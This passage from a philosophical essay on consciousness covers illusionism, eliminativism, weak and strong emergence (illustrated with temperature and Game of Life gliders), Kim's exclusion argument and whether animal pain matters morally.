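Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since the person's experience changes at both moments. The first burst occurred, but the second was largely missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) rules out poor equipment as the cause, because other parts of the brain responded strongly when the picture vanished, and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but they did not. Some of each theory's other predictions did better. The team declined to name a winner or to declare either theory refuted, and supporters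 of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data.

*Illuminating consciousness* (2026) points out that integrated information theory is meant to explain why any physical system has experiences at all, whereas workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available for report. If so, the trial may have compared theories of different things, which could support Irvine's view.

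On the other hand, people who disagreed about nearly everything else agreed on which results would count against their views, and the trial then produced such results. A concept that makes this kind of test possible has some scientific use. The test was possible partly because the trial avoided the problem Irvine describes. Nobody doubted that the participants saw the pictures, so forced choices and free reports would have given the same result.

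The problem returns wherever people do doubt it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice, which cannot say what they see. Crabs are an even harder case. If Irvine is right, a report on crabs should list what they can do when injured and leave out any verdict on whether they are sentient. A minister could still act on the list but would have to decide for herself which items matter.

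### Vague definitions and precise questions

Jacy Reese Anthis makes a stronger claim, that there is nothing for better measures to discover. Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, complains that people on both sides of the debate rely on analogies and intuitions, and offers a formal argument instead:

1. People define consciousness with phrases such as "what it is like to be" something, or by pointing to examples in their own experience.
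2. These definitions are imprecise. Even someone who knew everything about every being could not use them to sort beings into conscious and non-conscious.
3. People ask questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?" as if they had precise answers.
4. So the definitions don't fit the way people use the word.
5. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort all entities by whether, and how far, they have it.
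6. So consciousness does not exist.

Anthis denies that there is a property of consciousness that a person could share with a bat or a computer program. He doesn't deny what each of us points to when we say "this" while attending to a headache, which he calls consciousness as self-reference. He wants to keep the word for now, but he thinks a claim such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that this program is conscious" makes no sense. He argues that researchers should instead ask which capacities a being has, such as learning from reward or having mood-like states, and that people can then decide which of these to call consciousness.

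The fifth premise seems to imply that mountains don't exist either. Mount Davidson in San Francisco is 282 metres high, and surveying it would not show whether it is a mountain or a hill. Anthis accepts that mountainhood, wetness, brightness and baldness don't exist in his sense. He thinks this is harmless because nobody spends decades researching whether a raincoat is wet. People treat such words as names for loose clusters of things, and he wouldn't object if they treated "conscious" the same way.

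This makes the conclusion much less startling than it sounds. A climber on Everest is on a mountain, even if it is unclear whether Mount Davidson is one. If consciousness is like that, a man who has just shut his hand in a car door is definitely in pain, and only cases like the snail are unclear. Anthis says that readers who dislike his definition of existence can read him as asking whether consciousness is vaguer than we assume, and many people who believe in consciousness could agree that it is.

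Anthis also gives a weaker version of the fifth premise, which requires only that someone could classify the vast majority of entities. The concept of a mountain passes this test, since teacups, lakes and electrons are clearly not mountains. Consciousness would pass too, if teacups are clearly not conscious. Anthis thinks his argument still works, because in his view nobody can use the usual definitions to classify anything except, perhaps, themselves. The argument then depends on this extreme form of the second premise.

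Anthis supports that premise with an invented word. Suppose he draws several shapes, points to one and says, "That is a baltad." Nobody can then sort the other shapes into baltads and non-baltads, because he has no definition in mind and a single example doesn't provide one. He thinks that pointing to your own experience and calling it "conscious" likewise gives nobody else a way to classify other cases.

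But people first used the word "gold" in much the same way. Anthis says that people could discover whether a lump of metal was gold only once they had decided that gold was the element with a certain atomic number. If Kripke and Putnam are right about such words, the shared nature of the samples people called "gold" had settled what counted as gold long before that decision. A king who paid for a gold crown and received gilded lead had been cheated, even though neither he nor the goldsmith had heard of atoms. The shapes on the paper don't share a nature that could settle what "baltad" applies to.

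Whether "conscious" resembles "gold" or "baltad" depends partly on what brains are like, and Anthis concedes something close to this in a footnote. He imagines scientists switching off one circuit in people's brains, after which everyone reports that nothing has changed except that it no longer feels like anything to be them. Adding the circuit to an artificial system makes the system report feelings, and no other circuit has this effect. In that case, he says, the vagueness would hardly matter in practice. He thinks such a discovery extremely unlikely. He may be right, but then his argument relies on a prediction about brains as well as on the wording of definitions. The earlier case of the crow, which has the function of a workspace without the human neurons, supports his second premise better, because human samples have both the function and the neurons, which leaves open what could determine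 which of the two "conscious" refers to.

The vagueness of "consciousness" also makes it harder to argue that the word names nothing. To say that there are no witches, a person needs a fairly definite idea of what a witch would be. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) finds that definitions of "phenomenal" form a circle of synonyms. If so, "no experience is phenomenal" is as unclear as "some experiences are phenomenal", and people would do better to assert neither.

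### Rey's machine

The philosopher Georges Rey argued for the more radical claim in *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness* (Rey, 1983). He began from the success of theories that treat thinking as computation. These theories explain what people do by how they take in information, draw inferences, form preferences and represent their own states. A machine could do all of this, yet most people would deny that it was conscious. Rey concluded that consciousness plays no part in the explanation. Since we should believe only in what we need to explain our observations, he argued, we have no reason to think that we are conscious either.

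One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the machine would be conscious. People who define consciousness by what it does would naturally give this answer, and it turns Rey's argument into evidence that our intuitions about machines are unreliable. Another is to say that people have an ingredient the machine lacks, perhaps something in the chemistry of neurons. Rey can then ask what that ingredient explains, since the machine works without it.

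A third reply, which Chalmers made to Dennett, is that experience is one of the things a theory has to explain, so it doesn't have to be justified by its role in explaining something else. In *Rey cogitans*, a response to a later paper by Rey, Smith (1988) observes that consciousness is an embarrassment for people who identify mental states with computations, and that it would be convenient for them if someone could show that it doesn't exist.

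### Frankish's strong illusionism

If Rey is right, people are strongly convinced of something they have no reason to believe. According to Frankish, Rey later suggested that this happens because we form representations of our own and other people's experiences, and then suppose that some simple inner thing corresponds to them. For instance, we come to think of pain as a single thing that we feel and that makes others cry out. Frankish's strong illusionism is a broader programme for explaining the conviction. When you look at a ripe tomato, your brain enters a complicated state that records the colour, prepares various reactions and triggers associations. Frankish thinks that introspection registers this state but leaves out nearly all the detail, and so represents it as a simple reddish feel. In his view, nothing in the brain has such a feel, but you do have quasi-phenomenal redness, which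 is whatever physical property typically causes introspection to represent a reddish feel. It may turn out to be a mixture of properties with nothing else in common.

An illusionist who denies phenomenal states therefore still accepts quasi-phenomenal ones. The psychologist Richard Gregory built a wooden object that, from exactly the right angle, looks like a Penrose triangle, a solid figure that could not exist in three dimensions. In a comparison that Frankish borrows, Nicholas Humphrey likens the object to a brain state and the special angle to introspection. Someone can deny that the impossible triangle exists without denying that the wooden object does. Frankish rejects a theory of what conscious experiences are, but in a passage quoted in *Are Feels Real?*, he says that we certainly have them, including pains and pleasures, and that they affect us powerfully.

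Frankish would also let people go on talking about how experiences feel. He suggests treating such talk like the remark, after a performance of *King Lear*, that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. The remark is about a fictional king, not the actor's gestures, which were not heart-breaking in themselves. Nobody thinks it pointless, although there was no anguish on the stage. When most people talk about how experiences feel, however, they are like theatregoers who take the play for real.

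One of his arguments for illusionism comes from Chalmers, who set it out but did not accept it. If someone can fully explain why people believe in flying saucers without mentioning saucers, those beliefs are no longer evidence that saucers exist. Even many people who think consciousness is non-physical agree that brain processes fully explain why we say and believe that we are conscious. A zombie would say the same things with the same conviction, so our conviction is not evidence for a non-physical consciousness.

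This is a serious problem for dualists, but not obviously for materialists who think that pain is a brain process, because on their view pain is among the causes of the belief that one is in pain. Frankish has a more general argument against materialists. He argues that when something resists scientific explanation and is apparent only from one point of view, the likeliest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. Consciousness seems to fit that description, so if there is even a remote chance that we are wrong about its existence, he thinks we should conclude that we are wrong. Materialists can dispute that consciousness fits the description, since heat and life also resisted explanation for a long time before scientists explained them. Other realists deny that there is even a remote chance that we are wrong.

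### The seeming of an experience

One objection to calling consciousness an illusion is that having an illusion already involves experience. When a traveller in the desert sees a lake that isn't there, the scene still looks shimmering and blue to him. If nothing appeared to him at all, he wouldn't be under an illusion. The same objection applies to telling a woman in labour that her pain only seems to hurt. If that seeming is anything like the look of the lake, it is an experience, and an experience of seeming agony is agony. Searle writes that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality." Galen Strawson writes in The New York Review of Books that we know what consciousness is simply by having it.

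The objection is powerful because it appears to need no theory. It doesn't assume that pain is non-physical, private or impossible to describe, or that people are good at remembering, comparing or explaining their pains. It also casts doubt on the analogies that make illusionism attractive. Gregory's wooden object gives viewers a visual experience of a triangle, and a conjuror gives the audience an experience of a woman being sawn in half. If every familiar illusion works by producing an experience, illusionism can't use illusion to explain why experiences seem to exist when they don't.

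Frankish answers that "seems" has another sense. It may seem to you that your train is late without any special late-train feeling. You have taken in some information and are inclined to judge that the train is late. In the same way, he says, an experience seems to have a painful feel when introspection represents it as having one, which leads the person to judge, report and react accordingly. Such a representation can be false, and it need not feel like anything itself, because its causes and its role in the person's mind make it a representation of pain. Illusionists claim that the woman in labour has such representations, and that they are as vivid and as hard to dismiss as any experience is supposed to be.

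Illusionists still have to explain how these representations create an illusion of experience. Irvine and Sprevak report two doubts. Jesse Prinz asks why the representations should create such an illusion when most false beliefs do not. Katalin Balog asks where they get their content. People can think about Pegasus because they have seen wings and horses, but if nobody has ever had a painful feel, it is unclear what they could build the idea of one from. Frankish sketches a reply using the example of a credulous guest at a séance who points at some muslin and says "that kind of ectoplasm". The guest's concept combines a theory about ectoplasm with an ability to recognise the muslin. Our concept of a reddish feel may likewise combine a general idea of a simple, directly known property with an ability to recognise certain brain states. This helps to explain how a concept could be about nothing,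 but it does less to explain why the result should seem so vivid.

Clark makes a related objection in *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*. When you think about a unicorn, the animal doesn't exist, but the thought comes to you in some form, perhaps as the sound of the word or a picture of a horn. Clark argues that the sounds and colours are this form, so they are not further things that the thought could be wrong about. An illusionist can answer that thoughts need a form, as a document on a computer needs a pattern of charges, but that the form could be a pattern of neural firing with no qualities of its own. Clark replies that when he consults his experience, he finds colours and sounds, and nothing else that could be the form. The illusionist then says that this is exactly what Clark would find by introspection if illusionism were true.

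Realists and illusionists disagree about how a person knows she is in pain. Realists such as Strawson hold that she is directly acquainted with it, so the pain itself is part of what she knows and she cannot be mistaken. Frankish holds that a mind can know its own states only by representing them, and any representation can be inaccurate. He adds that direct acquaintance would have no effect on what a person says or does. A woman in labour needs a representation of her pain to remember it, complain of it or call for a midwife, and the certainty of acquaintance could not pass into that representation. A realist can accept that speech and memory are fallible and still think that the pain existed before she reported it. The realist counts the pain itself as data, whereas the illusionist counts her reports and reactions as the data and treats the pain, as the realist conceives of it, as one hypothesis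 about what explains them. Neither can cite the data against the other without first winning the argument over what the data are.

A realist might compromise by admitting that people can sometimes be wrong about how they feel. Shabasson tries to show the problem with this by imagining a chamber with two settings. On one, you spend ten minutes in a state of agony, but a machine makes the state seem delightful, and you remember it with pleasure. On the other, a delightful state seems agonising. He expects you would choose the agony that seems delightful. If so, you care only about how the state seems to you, and the supposed feel underneath plays no part in your choice. His argument gives realists a good reason not to separate how a state feels from how it seems. But Strawson never separated them, so he can say that the first setting contains no agony.

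*Eliminativism about Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the idea that introspection presents experiences as having phenomenal properties. It argues that philosophers mistakenly introduced these properties later, when theorizing about what introspection tells us. If that is right, there is no universal illusion to explain, so the view avoids that part of the dispute. But someone who has never read any philosophy can still insist that childbirth hurts, and an eliminativist of this kind has to say whether she is right.

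Frankish doesn't claim to have refuted the realist's conviction. In his reply to his critics, he grants that it is potent, but says that while neuroscience is still at an early stage, the rational policy is not to trust it and to see how far an illusionist programme gets. This is reasonable advice for someone who thinks the conviction could be false, but it would seem pointless to someone who thinks it could not be.

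### Tomasik's three descriptions of one world

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik treats keeping or dropping "consciousness" as largely a choice of wording. He says he holds three views at once: that consciousness consists of certain algorithms that physical processes carry out to varying degrees, that "consciousness" is a poor concept we should replace with more specific ones, and that some consciousness is present in every computation. He believes all three views describe exactly the same world.

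Tomasik recommends the eliminating version as an exercise. He suggests picturing a person and an insect as a racing car and a toy car, two machines that share some parts and differ in size and complexity, rather than imagining that a light is on inside the person and off inside the insect. He applies this to a paper by Lynne Sneddon and colleagues, who tabulated signs of pain in different groups of animals and treated them as evidence of a possible experience. Tomasik replies that these signs, together with the processing inside the animal, are what we mean by "pain". On his view, the eight criteria for crabs and octopuses would be part of a description of the animals' pain, and once scientists had filled in the rest, there would be no further question about whether it hurt. Scientists could still be uncertain, because they know little about what happens inside a crab.

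Tomasik's equivalence holds only if there are no facts beyond what physical systems are and do. In support, he quotes Chalmers, who says that for type-A materialists, denying consciousness and defining it by its functions differ only in terminology. Others will not accept the equivalence. Strawson thinks that one of the three descriptions leaves out the pain. Tomasik calls his own panpsychism a poetic way of talking about physics, but a panpsychist who thinks that electrons have their own experiences is making a factual claim about electrons.

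For people who accept eliminativism, calling an animal conscious is a choice of words and not a discovery, but that choice still affects how they treat the animal. Sentientists expect to find out which beings are conscious and to infer from this which beings matter. If Tomasik is right, scientists can finish describing a crab without having said whether it is conscious, and anyone who then calls it conscious has partly decided how much to care about it. Tomasik accepts this because he already thinks moral values are projections of the people who hold them. A moral realist would want to know what makes one such decision better than another. Even Tomasik advises readers to combine eliminativism with more intuitive ways of thinking about consciousness, so that its moral applications "stay on the right track".

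## Whether an emergent property can be real and morally relevant

Suppose scientists describe everything that happens inside a crab without once using the word "conscious". It may then seem that the word has no work left to do, and an eliminativist could argue as follows:

1. Consciousness arises from simpler processes, such as the firing of neurons, that are not themselves conscious.
2. Scientists could in principle describe these processes completely without mentioning consciousness.
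3. Once they had done so, there would be nothing left for "consciousness" to name.
4. People can therefore drop the concept, in ethics as well as in science.

Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk presents a version of this argument as a diagram. Signals enter the brain, a yellow star marks the stage at which consciousness supposedly appears, and the person comes to believe they have qualia. Tomasik then removes the star and keeps the belief, just as someone might explain a belief in flying saucers without assuming that the saucers exist.

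This counts against consciousness as an extra ingredient, but a materialist who thinks pain is a brain process never needed the star.

Step 3 goes wrong by moving from "explained by simpler processes" to "nothing but simpler processes", and from there to "unreal". "Nothing but" can mean that a thing has no further ingredients. A football crowd is nothing but people in this sense, and it can still crush someone against a barrier. The phrase can also mean that the thing doesn't exist, as when a doctor says that a patient's curse is nothing but indigestion. Steps 1 and 2 support only the first meaning, but the conclusion follows only from the second.

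An explanation may show that what people believed in doesn't exist, as with witches, or reduce it to something more basic, as with water. To know which an explanation of consciousness would do, we need a way to tell when something made of simpler parts is real. Tomasik doesn't deny that such things can be real. He calls consciousness "something of a fiction" but then says that this is too strong, and that he means it is a fiction only in the way that nations or tables are. Something can be a fiction in this sense and still have effects, as a table does when it supports a plate.

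### Temperature

Physicists dropped caloric, the fluid that supposedly made things hot, but they kept temperature and explained it. The simplest case is an ideal monatomic gas, an imaginary gas of single atoms that take up no room and don't attract each other. Helium at room temperature comes close. In such a gas,

mean kinetic energy per atom = (3/2)kT,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the mean is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

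No single atom in the gas has a temperature. An atom has kinetic energy, but this changes with each collision, while the temperature of the gas stays the same. The energy in the formula is an average, and it includes only motion relative to the gas as a whole. A flask of helium therefore gets no warmer when the train carrying it speeds up, even though its atoms move along the track with the train.

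A litre of helium at 300 kelvins and ordinary pressure contains about 2.4 × 10²² atoms. A complete description, even in the simplified physics of the ideal gas, would need six numbers for each atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. An engineer needs only a few numbers for the whole flask. If she seals it and heats it to 600 kelvins, she can predict that the pressure will double, whatever any particular atom does. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) makes the same point using pressure, which compresses a vast amount of information about molecules into one number.

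The formula specifies what the temperature of this gas consists in, and nobody takes it as evidence that the gas has no temperature. An argument with the same form as steps 1 to 4 would therefore lead to the false conclusion that helium has no temperature.

### A glider in the Game of Life

Temperature is an emergent property in the broad sense that a whole has it but its parts don't. The encyclopedia entry *Emergence* credits the term to the nineteenth-century writer G. H. Lewes. Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that the broad sense covers a great deal, including properties of filing cabinets and decks of cards. Philosophers who want a more interesting sense often turn to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life.

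The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each tick of the clock, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and they don't mention movement. But some arrangements of cells seem to travel. In the best known, the glider, five cells are on at each tick:

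```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

After four ticks the original shape reappears one cell further down and one further to the right. The cells have only turned on and off, without moving. Someone who knew the rules might never have guessed that a glider was possible.

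Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent, by which he means they are unexpected given the rules but deducible from the rules and the starting position. Surprise depends on the observer, and he accepts that emergence in this sense is partly psychological. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, wants a definition that doesn't depend on an observer. He proposes that a state of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules and the external conditions, including the starting position, but only by simulating the system step by step.

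Bedau's example is the R pentomino, another arrangement of five cells. It throws off debris and gliders before settling down after 1,103 ticks, and nobody has found a way to predict when it will settle except by running it. If there is no shortcut, even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through every tick, only faster. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what can be derived still concerns our knowledge and not the world. Huneman (2008), defending a similar definition in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, replies that whether a process has a shortcut does not depend on anyone's cognitive abilities.

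By Bedau's definition, the path of a lone glider isn't weakly emergent, because anyone can work out its position after 400 ticks by adding 100 to its row and column. But everything about the glider and the R pentomino follows from the cells and the rules, and both definitions require this of a weakly emergent property. So if consciousness is weakly emergent, neuroscientists don't have to find an extra ingredient to explain it.

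### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, ties a pattern's reality to how much easier prediction becomes once we notice it. This is nearly the opposite of being hard to predict, which doesn't make something real. His example is a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray specks, describing the bars and listing the specks takes far fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the list. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

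Gliders pass this test. On an otherwise empty grid of a million cells, listing the state of every cell takes a million bits. Once the sender and receiver have agreed how to draw gliders, the glider's position takes about 20 bits, and its direction and current shape take four more. Working out the grid 400 ticks later cell by cell would mean applying the rules 400 million times. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can just add 100 to each of the glider's two coordinates, provided that nothing gets in its way.

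Higher-level descriptions can reduce the effort of prediction much further. Conway proved that the game can contain a working general-purpose computer, and one estimate puts a version that also copies itself at about 10¹³ cells. Such a computer could play chess, and an observer who realised it was doing so could often predict what trillions of cells would do next by working out the best move. Dennett thinks we do the same with each other. If someone throws a brick at a man's head, we expect the man to duck, and nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

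Dennett was defending the concept of belief against Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace it. He grants that a complete account of the brain would correctly predict some things that we get wrong when we reason from people's beliefs. But using that account might be so laborious that nobody would give up talking about beliefs. Dennett also expects a real pattern to be useful for making predictions. Astrologers claim to see patterns, but he observes that nobody has got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others".

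Pain seems to pass the test as well. A vet who knows that a dog is in pain from a broken leg can predict that it will limp, refuse food, snap if she touches the leg, and settle down after a painkiller. She could not make these predictions from a list of what each of the dog's neurons was doing.

But Dennett's paper is about beliefs, and extending it to phenomenal consciousness takes another step. A zombie dog would limp and snap in the same way, so the pattern in its behaviour and brain would be equally real. If being in pain consists in having such a pattern, as some materialists think, Dennett's test shows that pain exists. Chalmers can accept the test and still say that it leaves out how pain feels. Frankish can accept it too, since he agrees that people have pains and denies only that pains have a phenomenal feel. The test defeats the argument that consciousness is unreal because it consists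 in simpler things, but Frankish and Rey have other arguments.

### Whether higher-level causes have any work to do

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a different difficulty, the exclusion argument. Suppose a man has a toothache and phones his dentist. We would say that the pain made him do it. But activity in his neurons was enough to move his hand to the phone, and Kim asks what was left for the pain to do. His argument has four steps:

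1. If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
2. The pain is distinct from the physical cause of the man's movement.
3. Our movements don't regularly have two separate causes that are each enough, as a death does when two snipers hit the victim at once.
4. So the pain did not cause the movement.

The simplest reply is to reject step 2. If the pain is the neural activity, there is only one cause, with two names. Kim favoured this reply wherever it was available. He thought we could define many mental states by what they do, and then identify each one with whatever does that in a given kind of creature. But he doubted that this could capture how a pain feels, and concluded that the feeling itself probably has no effects.

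Some materialists don't want to identify pain with human neural activity, because an octopus might be in pain without it. They have another reply in Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle, and it pecks. Being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but being red seems to have played a part too, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Being scarlet is a way of being red, so the two don't compete as the two snipers do. In the same way, one exact sequence of firing neurons may be a way of being in pain. If a few neurons had fired differently, the man would still have been in pain and would still have phoned.

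Dennett defends causes of this sort on the grounds that scientists look for causes by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. He imagines a sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, whereas changing the colour of the letters makes less difference. The meaning is therefore a cause of the crowd, even though the sign affects people only through light and nerves.

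A defender of Kim can answer that this explains which facts are useful for prediction, but that the neurons are still the only causes. The same reasoning, however, applies outside the brain. If only the smallest parts of things cause anything, the temperature of steam has never burst a boiler, and if physics has no smallest parts, nothing has ever caused anything. Kim tried to limit the argument by pointing out that large objects have causal powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram stone can break a window that a single grain of it would not, and its weight is an ordinary physical property of the whole stone. But materialists can then ask why a pattern in a whole brain shouldn't have causal powers in the same way.

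Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* also describes a sense in which weakly emergent wholes affect their parts. These effects have to work through the parts. In the Game of Life, an arrangement of cells called an eater can destroy a glider that runs into it, while every cell follows the usual rules.

The exclusion argument is therefore only a minor problem for pain that consists in neural activity. It is much more serious for non-physical pain, which really would be a second cause. Even then, the argument would show only that pain has no effects. Pain with no effects could still hurt, and someone who cares about suffering would still have a reason to prevent it if they could find out where it occurred.

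### What strong emergence would buy

Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case, and he argues for this with thought experiments about zombies and the colour scientist Mary. In his view, physical facts still determine what a person experiences, but only because extra laws of nature connect brain states with experiences. Physicists could not derive these laws from the rest of physics, just as they could not derive the existence of electric charge from the law of gravity.

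The philosopher C. D. Broad proposed laws of this kind in the 1920s and called them trans-ordinal laws, because they connect one order of things with another. He imagined an archangel who knew the exact structure of ammonia and could do any calculation. Broad thought the archangel could predict what ammonia would do inside a nose, but not what it would smell like. He also suspected that no one could deduce the properties of some chemical compounds from those of their elements. Physicists soon proved him wrong about this by using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds. His mistake is a reason for caution about claiming that something can never be deduced, but it doesn't settle whether the smell can be, because quantum mechanics has not explained it.

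If consciousness were strongly emergent, there would be a fact about whether the crow is conscious that doesn't depend on how people use words or what they decide. A law of nature would link experience to the broadcasting function that the crow may share with us, to the human neurons that it lacks, or to something else.

| | If consciousness is weakly emergent | If it is strongly emergent |
|---|---|---|
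| What determines whether a being is conscious | Its parts and their arrangement | Its parts and their arrangement, together with extra laws |
| New fundamental laws | None | At least one |
| Effects on behaviour | Through the parts | None, or effects that ordinary physics leaves out |
| Whether there is a fact about the crow | Depends on what "conscious" names | Yes, if the extra laws are exact |

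If experience adds nothing to what physics already predicts, it has no effect on behaviour, including on what people say about it. If it does have effects of its own, the known laws for particles are incomplete, and particles in some brains should behave in ways that those laws don't predict. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in such effects and thinks they are most likely to be found in quantum mechanics, but he knows of no established example. Bedau finds causal powers of this kind "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed in 1997 that philosophers looking for scientific support kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old, which suggested to him that no scientists were making progress on the idea.

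Type-B materialists need no new law, because they think a pain and a brain process are one thing under two descriptions. But without such a law, they are left with the question of what "conscious" refers to.

Even if such a law existed, researchers would have to work it out from the reports of humans, who have both the function and the neurons.

### Injuries, promises and persons

Most of what people care about morally is at least as far from fundamental physics as pain is. This weakens one possible objection, that weakly emergent things are real but can't matter morally because morality must rest on something more fundamental than a useful way of summarising what neurons do.

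When a dog breaks its leg, the molecules in the bone stay much the same and only their arrangement changes. A promise is even harder to identify from the particles involved. If Anna promises her neighbour that she will feed his cat, a physicist could record every vibration in the air without detecting an obligation. Although the promise depends on a language, a custom of relying on what people say, and the neighbour having gone away because of it, Anna still does wrong if she breaks it and the cat goes hungry.

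If only fundamental properties could matter morally, injuries and promises would not matter, and neither would theft, betrayal or almost anything else that people blame each other for. Only properties such as mass and charge would be left, and these give nobody a reason to care for an animal.

A critic may object that these examples show only that complicated things can matter because of something else. A broken leg may matter only because it hurts, and a broken promise only because it lets someone down. Perhaps things that matter for their own sake must be simple. But valuing a thing for its own sake means not valuing it merely for the sake of something else, however many parts it has. Most people think that persons matter for their own sake, and unless persons are souls, they consist of cells in a very complicated arrangement.

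It is also unclear why being fundamental would make a property more morally relevant. Tomasik has asked why anyone should care more about a "pain particle", if physicists found one, than about what happens in a suffering animal's brain. If the particle turned up in a rock, people might start to worry about the rock, but only because they took the particle as a sign of suffering, not because it was fundamental.

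Tomasik describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat and lists what is happening inside it. Harmful signals are spreading through its brain, its fear system is active, stress hormones are flooding its body, and the connections between its neurons are changing to store the memory. He says the list moves him almost as much as the thought of the fish's agony. He takes the list to be a description of the suffering, so for him the explanation hasn't made the suffering disappear.

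He was already committed to preventing suffering, though, and he doesn't assume that the list will affect everyone in the same way. He cites evidence from Anthony Jack and colleagues that people find it hard to think about minds and mechanisms at the same time. He also worries that someone who sees brains only as physical systems may start to value the ones that seem most intricate or beautiful. He thinks people have to imagine themselves as the victim to appreciate how bad torture is. That is a practical reason to keep a word for suffering even after scientists have explained it. The word groups together what happens in a fish, a dog and a man with toothache, whereas a complete list of their neurons would make it hard to see what they have in common.

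### Rival patterns and blurred edges

Temperature is a favourable comparison for consciousness because it turned out to have a single general definition, which is unusual. Physicists define it by how a system's disorder, or entropy, changes as the system gains energy. This definition covers helium, a block of iron, whose atoms vibrate in place, and even an oven containing only radiation, although the formula for helium doesn't apply to all three. Jade has no such unity. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that jewellers had been using the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both minerals are real, but jade is not a single mineral.

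"Consciousness" could be like either of these. Dennett's test doesn't settle which, because several patterns in the same data can pass it. Gładziejewski gives the string 0110111001101110 as an example. Copying it out takes 16 bits. Writing "01" eight times takes 12, two for the pattern and ten to correct the ten wrong digits. Writing "01101111" twice takes 10, eight for the pattern and two for corrections. (These totals leave out the bits needed to say "repeat".) Both descriptions are shorter than the string, so both capture a pattern that is really there, but they differ on half of the digits. Gładziejewski notes that whether a description fits doesn't depend on anyone's choice, though people's goals help determine which one they use.

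Dennett accepts the same result for minds. Two people could interpret a woman's beliefs differently, predict her behaviour equally well over the years, and still disagree about what she will do on a particular day, and no deeper fact would show which of them had described her real beliefs. Similarly, the function and the neurons that might each be called "consciousness" could both be real patterns in a human brain. Showing that both are real would not show which one the crow needs to count as conscious.

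A property can also be real without having a sharp boundary. In a gas of N atoms that can exchange heat with its surroundings, the average energy per atom at any moment typically differs from (3/2)kT by a fraction of about √(2/(3N)). For a litre of helium this is about five parts in a trillion, too little for any thermometer to detect. For 100 atoms it is about 8 per cent, and for one atom about 80 per cent. The average becomes steadily less useful as atoms are removed, but no single removal makes it useless. If consciousness depends on many neurons working together, it may be as real in a dog as temperature is in a litre of helium, and still fade out gradually in smaller and simpler brains.

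A property can also be real without mattering. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It has an exact location, but nobody has any reason to care where it is. Gliders are far more useful, and they keep their shape, travel and come to an end, but no one thinks an eater wrongs a glider by destroying it in four ticks.

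## Whether consciousness still matters once explained, and what could replace it

Suppose neuroscientists discover that human pain consists in broadcasting a certain kind of signal across the brain, that crabs do the same, and that every animal either clearly does this or clearly doesn't. The cook would then know that crabs feel pain. But some real patterns, such as gliders, don't matter, so the cook could still ask why broadcasting a signal is bad for a crab. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that materialists can no longer rely on the usual answer.

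### The argument from justification

Pain seems obviously bad to anyone who attends to it. The philosopher William Seager, whom Kammerer quotes, writes that experiences have a subjective component that "so to speak, directly reveals their value". The argument against relying on this runs as follows:

1. Our main reason for thinking that pain matters in a special way is that introspection seems to show us that it does.
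2. If materialism is true, introspection misleads us about experience. Pain seems simple, non-physical and immediately known, and it is none of these.
3. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, we should be wary of trusting it about what pain is worth.
4. So our main reason for thinking that pain matters in a special way is much weaker than it seemed.

Kammerer thinks materialists lose justification for believing that pain is specially bad, though it may still be so. They are like someone who buys a painting as a Vermeer on a dealer's word, then finds out that the dealer can't tell a Vermeer from a Rembrandt. The painting may still be a Vermeer, but the buyer has lost the reason for thinking so. Kammerer leaves open whether materialists lose all their justification or only some of it. At the least, he says, their belief about pain becomes one moral impression among many, and many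 moral impressions have turned out to be wrong.

This argument depends on weaker assumptions than the one about the crow. It would hold even if "conscious" named a single property that every animal either definitely had or definitely lacked, because we could still ask why that property should matter.

Some philosophers, including Kammerer, think we know that pain is bad by reflecting on the concept of pain, since a person can tell that a kind of pain they have never had would be bad. Kammerer argues that this makes things worse for the materialist, because people get the concept from introspection, and if nothing in the brain fits it, whatever follows from the concept may not apply to what is in the brain. Similarly, a sailor who mistakes manatees for mermaids can't learn whether manatees sing by reflecting on his idea of a mermaid.

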